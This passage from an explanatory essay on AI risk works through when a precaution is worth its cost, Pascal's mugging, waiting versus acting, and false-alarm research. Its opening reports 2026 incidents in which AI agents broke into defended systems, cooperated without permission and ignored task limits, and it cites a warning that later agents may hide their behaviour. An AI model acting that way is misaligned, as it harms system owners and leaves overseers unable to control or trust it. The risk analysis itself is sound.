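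The "low" rating is even weaker evidence about long-term danger. It comes from the company that sells the model, and it is compatible with Hubinger's warning, since he also rated the risk from existing models as low. An outside evaluator's rating would deserve more weight, but it too would mainly concern the model examined.

The events of 2026 therefore support the claims that agents can break into defended systems, cooperate without permission and ignore limits on a task. They give some support to the claim that the people responsible may react too late. They provide almost no evidence about whether AI research will accelerate itself, whether agents will hold hostile aims for years, or whether either would lead to mass death. Kokotajlo told the senators that automated companies would have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one in July. He may be right, but the July attack can't show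 what goals such a swarm would have or whether people could stop it.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Neither 9% nor 1% says what to do. Let p be the probability of the harm if people take no further precautions, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of a precaution, and q the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the total expected cost is C + (1 − q)pL. The precaution is worth taking if

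C + (1 − q)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − q)pL from both sides leaves C < qpL, so the action threshold is

p = C / (qL)

If the precaution costs 1% of L and removes a fifth of the risk, the threshold is 0.01/0.2, or 5%. The worried reader at 9% should take it and the sceptic at 1% should not. Other precautions give different results:

| Precaution | Cost as a share of L | Share of risk removed | Threshold |
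|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Slower development of the strongest models | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Long worldwide halt | 5% | 50% | 10% |

Both readers should accept the incident reports and reject the halt. They need to settle their disagreement about the danger only when a precaution's threshold lies between their two estimates.

The value of q is at least as uncertain as p. Estimating it requires saying which step towards the harm a precaution would block, which is difficult while the later steps are so vague. A precaution can also make things worse. Opponents of slowing AI argue that a slowdown would give China the lead. If China then took less care, q could be negative, in which case the precaution would not be worth taking even if it were free.

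### The objection from huge losses

If L is the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, then a cost of 1% of L is as bad as eight million deaths. At $1 million a life, which is less than regulators in rich countries usually assume, that is $8 trillion. A slowdown that cost $1 trillion and removed a fifth of the risk would have a threshold of 0.6%, so the sceptic who puts the risk at 1% should support it too.

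Critics object that this reasoning justifies almost anything. If L includes the 10¹⁷ future lives in Kent's collider calculation, the threshold for spending $1 trillion falls to about one in 20 billion. Anyone with a barely possible story about extinction could then demand the money, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

This is a good objection to acting on tiny probabilities. At one in 20 billion, as with the dropped pencil, nobody can tell whether a precaution lowers the risk of extinction or raises it, so a huge L gives no guidance. At that level, the chance that the argument is wrong also matters far more than the stated figure. And because money is limited, precautions have to be compared by their expected benefit per dollar, pqL/C. L is the same for all precautions meant to prevent extinction, so the best of them is the one with the highest pq/C. Precautions against a far-fetched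 danger would usually rank below those against pandemics or nuclear war.

The objection is much weaker against an estimate of 1%. People insure their homes against fire even though the chance of one in a given year is less than 1%. Someone who believes the 1% figure needs a different reason to refuse a cheap precaution, such as doubt that it would work.

### Waiting and reversibility

The threshold formula compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait and learn more. Suppose L is 100 units, C is 1 and q is 0.2. For the worried reader, acting now has an expected benefit of 0.09 × 20 − 1, or about 0.8 units. Now suppose that a year of research would reveal for certain whether the danger is real, but that the delay would reduce the share of the risk the precaution removes to 15%. The reader would take the precaution only if the danger was real, so waiting has an expected benefit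 of 0.09 × (15 − 1), or about 1.3 units. Waiting is better, even though 9% is above the threshold.

If delay reduced the share of risk the precaution removes to 5%, waiting would be worth only about 0.4 units, and acting now would be better. The two options are equally good when the precaution keeps about half its effect if it is delayed.

Real research rarely gives certainty in a year, and the harm might come before the results. Cotra doubts that waiting will bring clearer evidence, because later agents may hide their behaviour better. These problems strengthen the case for precautions that also produce information, such as outside evaluators and incident reports. Even the sceptic would gain from them, because a 1% chance of finding a real danger in time to act has some value.

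Whether people can undo a mistake also matters. Officials could store the swine flu vaccine but couldn't take back an injection, while the biologists could end their pause. A developer can't recall a model once it has published it for anyone to copy, but it can delay publication and still go ahead later. This favours short pauses with a review date over permanent bans, though a pause isn't fully reversible if a rival gains a lasting lead in the meantime.

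### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Acting on a mistaken warning may also lead people to ignore a sound one later. The evidence from tornadoes is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), tornadoes killed an expected 12 to 29% more people, with other measured factors held constant. This effect was about as large as that of warning times. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

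Places with many false alarms may differ in ways that these figures don't capture, and survey results conflict. The surveys in *Cry Wolf Effect?* found that the actual false alarm rate where people lived did not predict whether they took shelter. Research on hurricanes has found no clear effect of false alarms either.

An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave people in Britain 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons and asked how much they would spend on protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, the researchers randomly assigned each person to receive accurate forecasts, forecasts with many false alarms or forecasts that missed many extremes. The false-alarm group received a false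 alarm in about 47% of seasons, compared with 14% for the group with accurate forecasts.

People who had seen many false alarms paid less for protection when they received a warning. But they still paid more when the forecast probability was higher, and that effect was much larger. Missed alarms made people pay more whether or not they received a warning. People who had experienced them were also less sensitive to the probability in a warning, so they were more likely to overpay when the risk was low. If governments react the same way, a surprise like the July attack could lead them to accept poor precautions as readily as good ones.

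Explaining false alarms seems to help. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Brenda Mackie writes that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, though repeated false alarms can weaken their response.

The threshold can include this cost. If acting on a false alarm does extra damage D by weakening later responses, the precaution is worth taking when qpL > C + (1 − p)D, and the threshold becomes

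p = (C + D) / (qL + D)

If C and D are each 1% of L and q is 0.2, the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%, just above the worried reader's estimate. Nobody has measured D for warnings of global catastrophe, which are much rarer than tornado warnings. The experiment suggests that D would be smaller if the people giving a warning stated a probability and the public could see why they acted.
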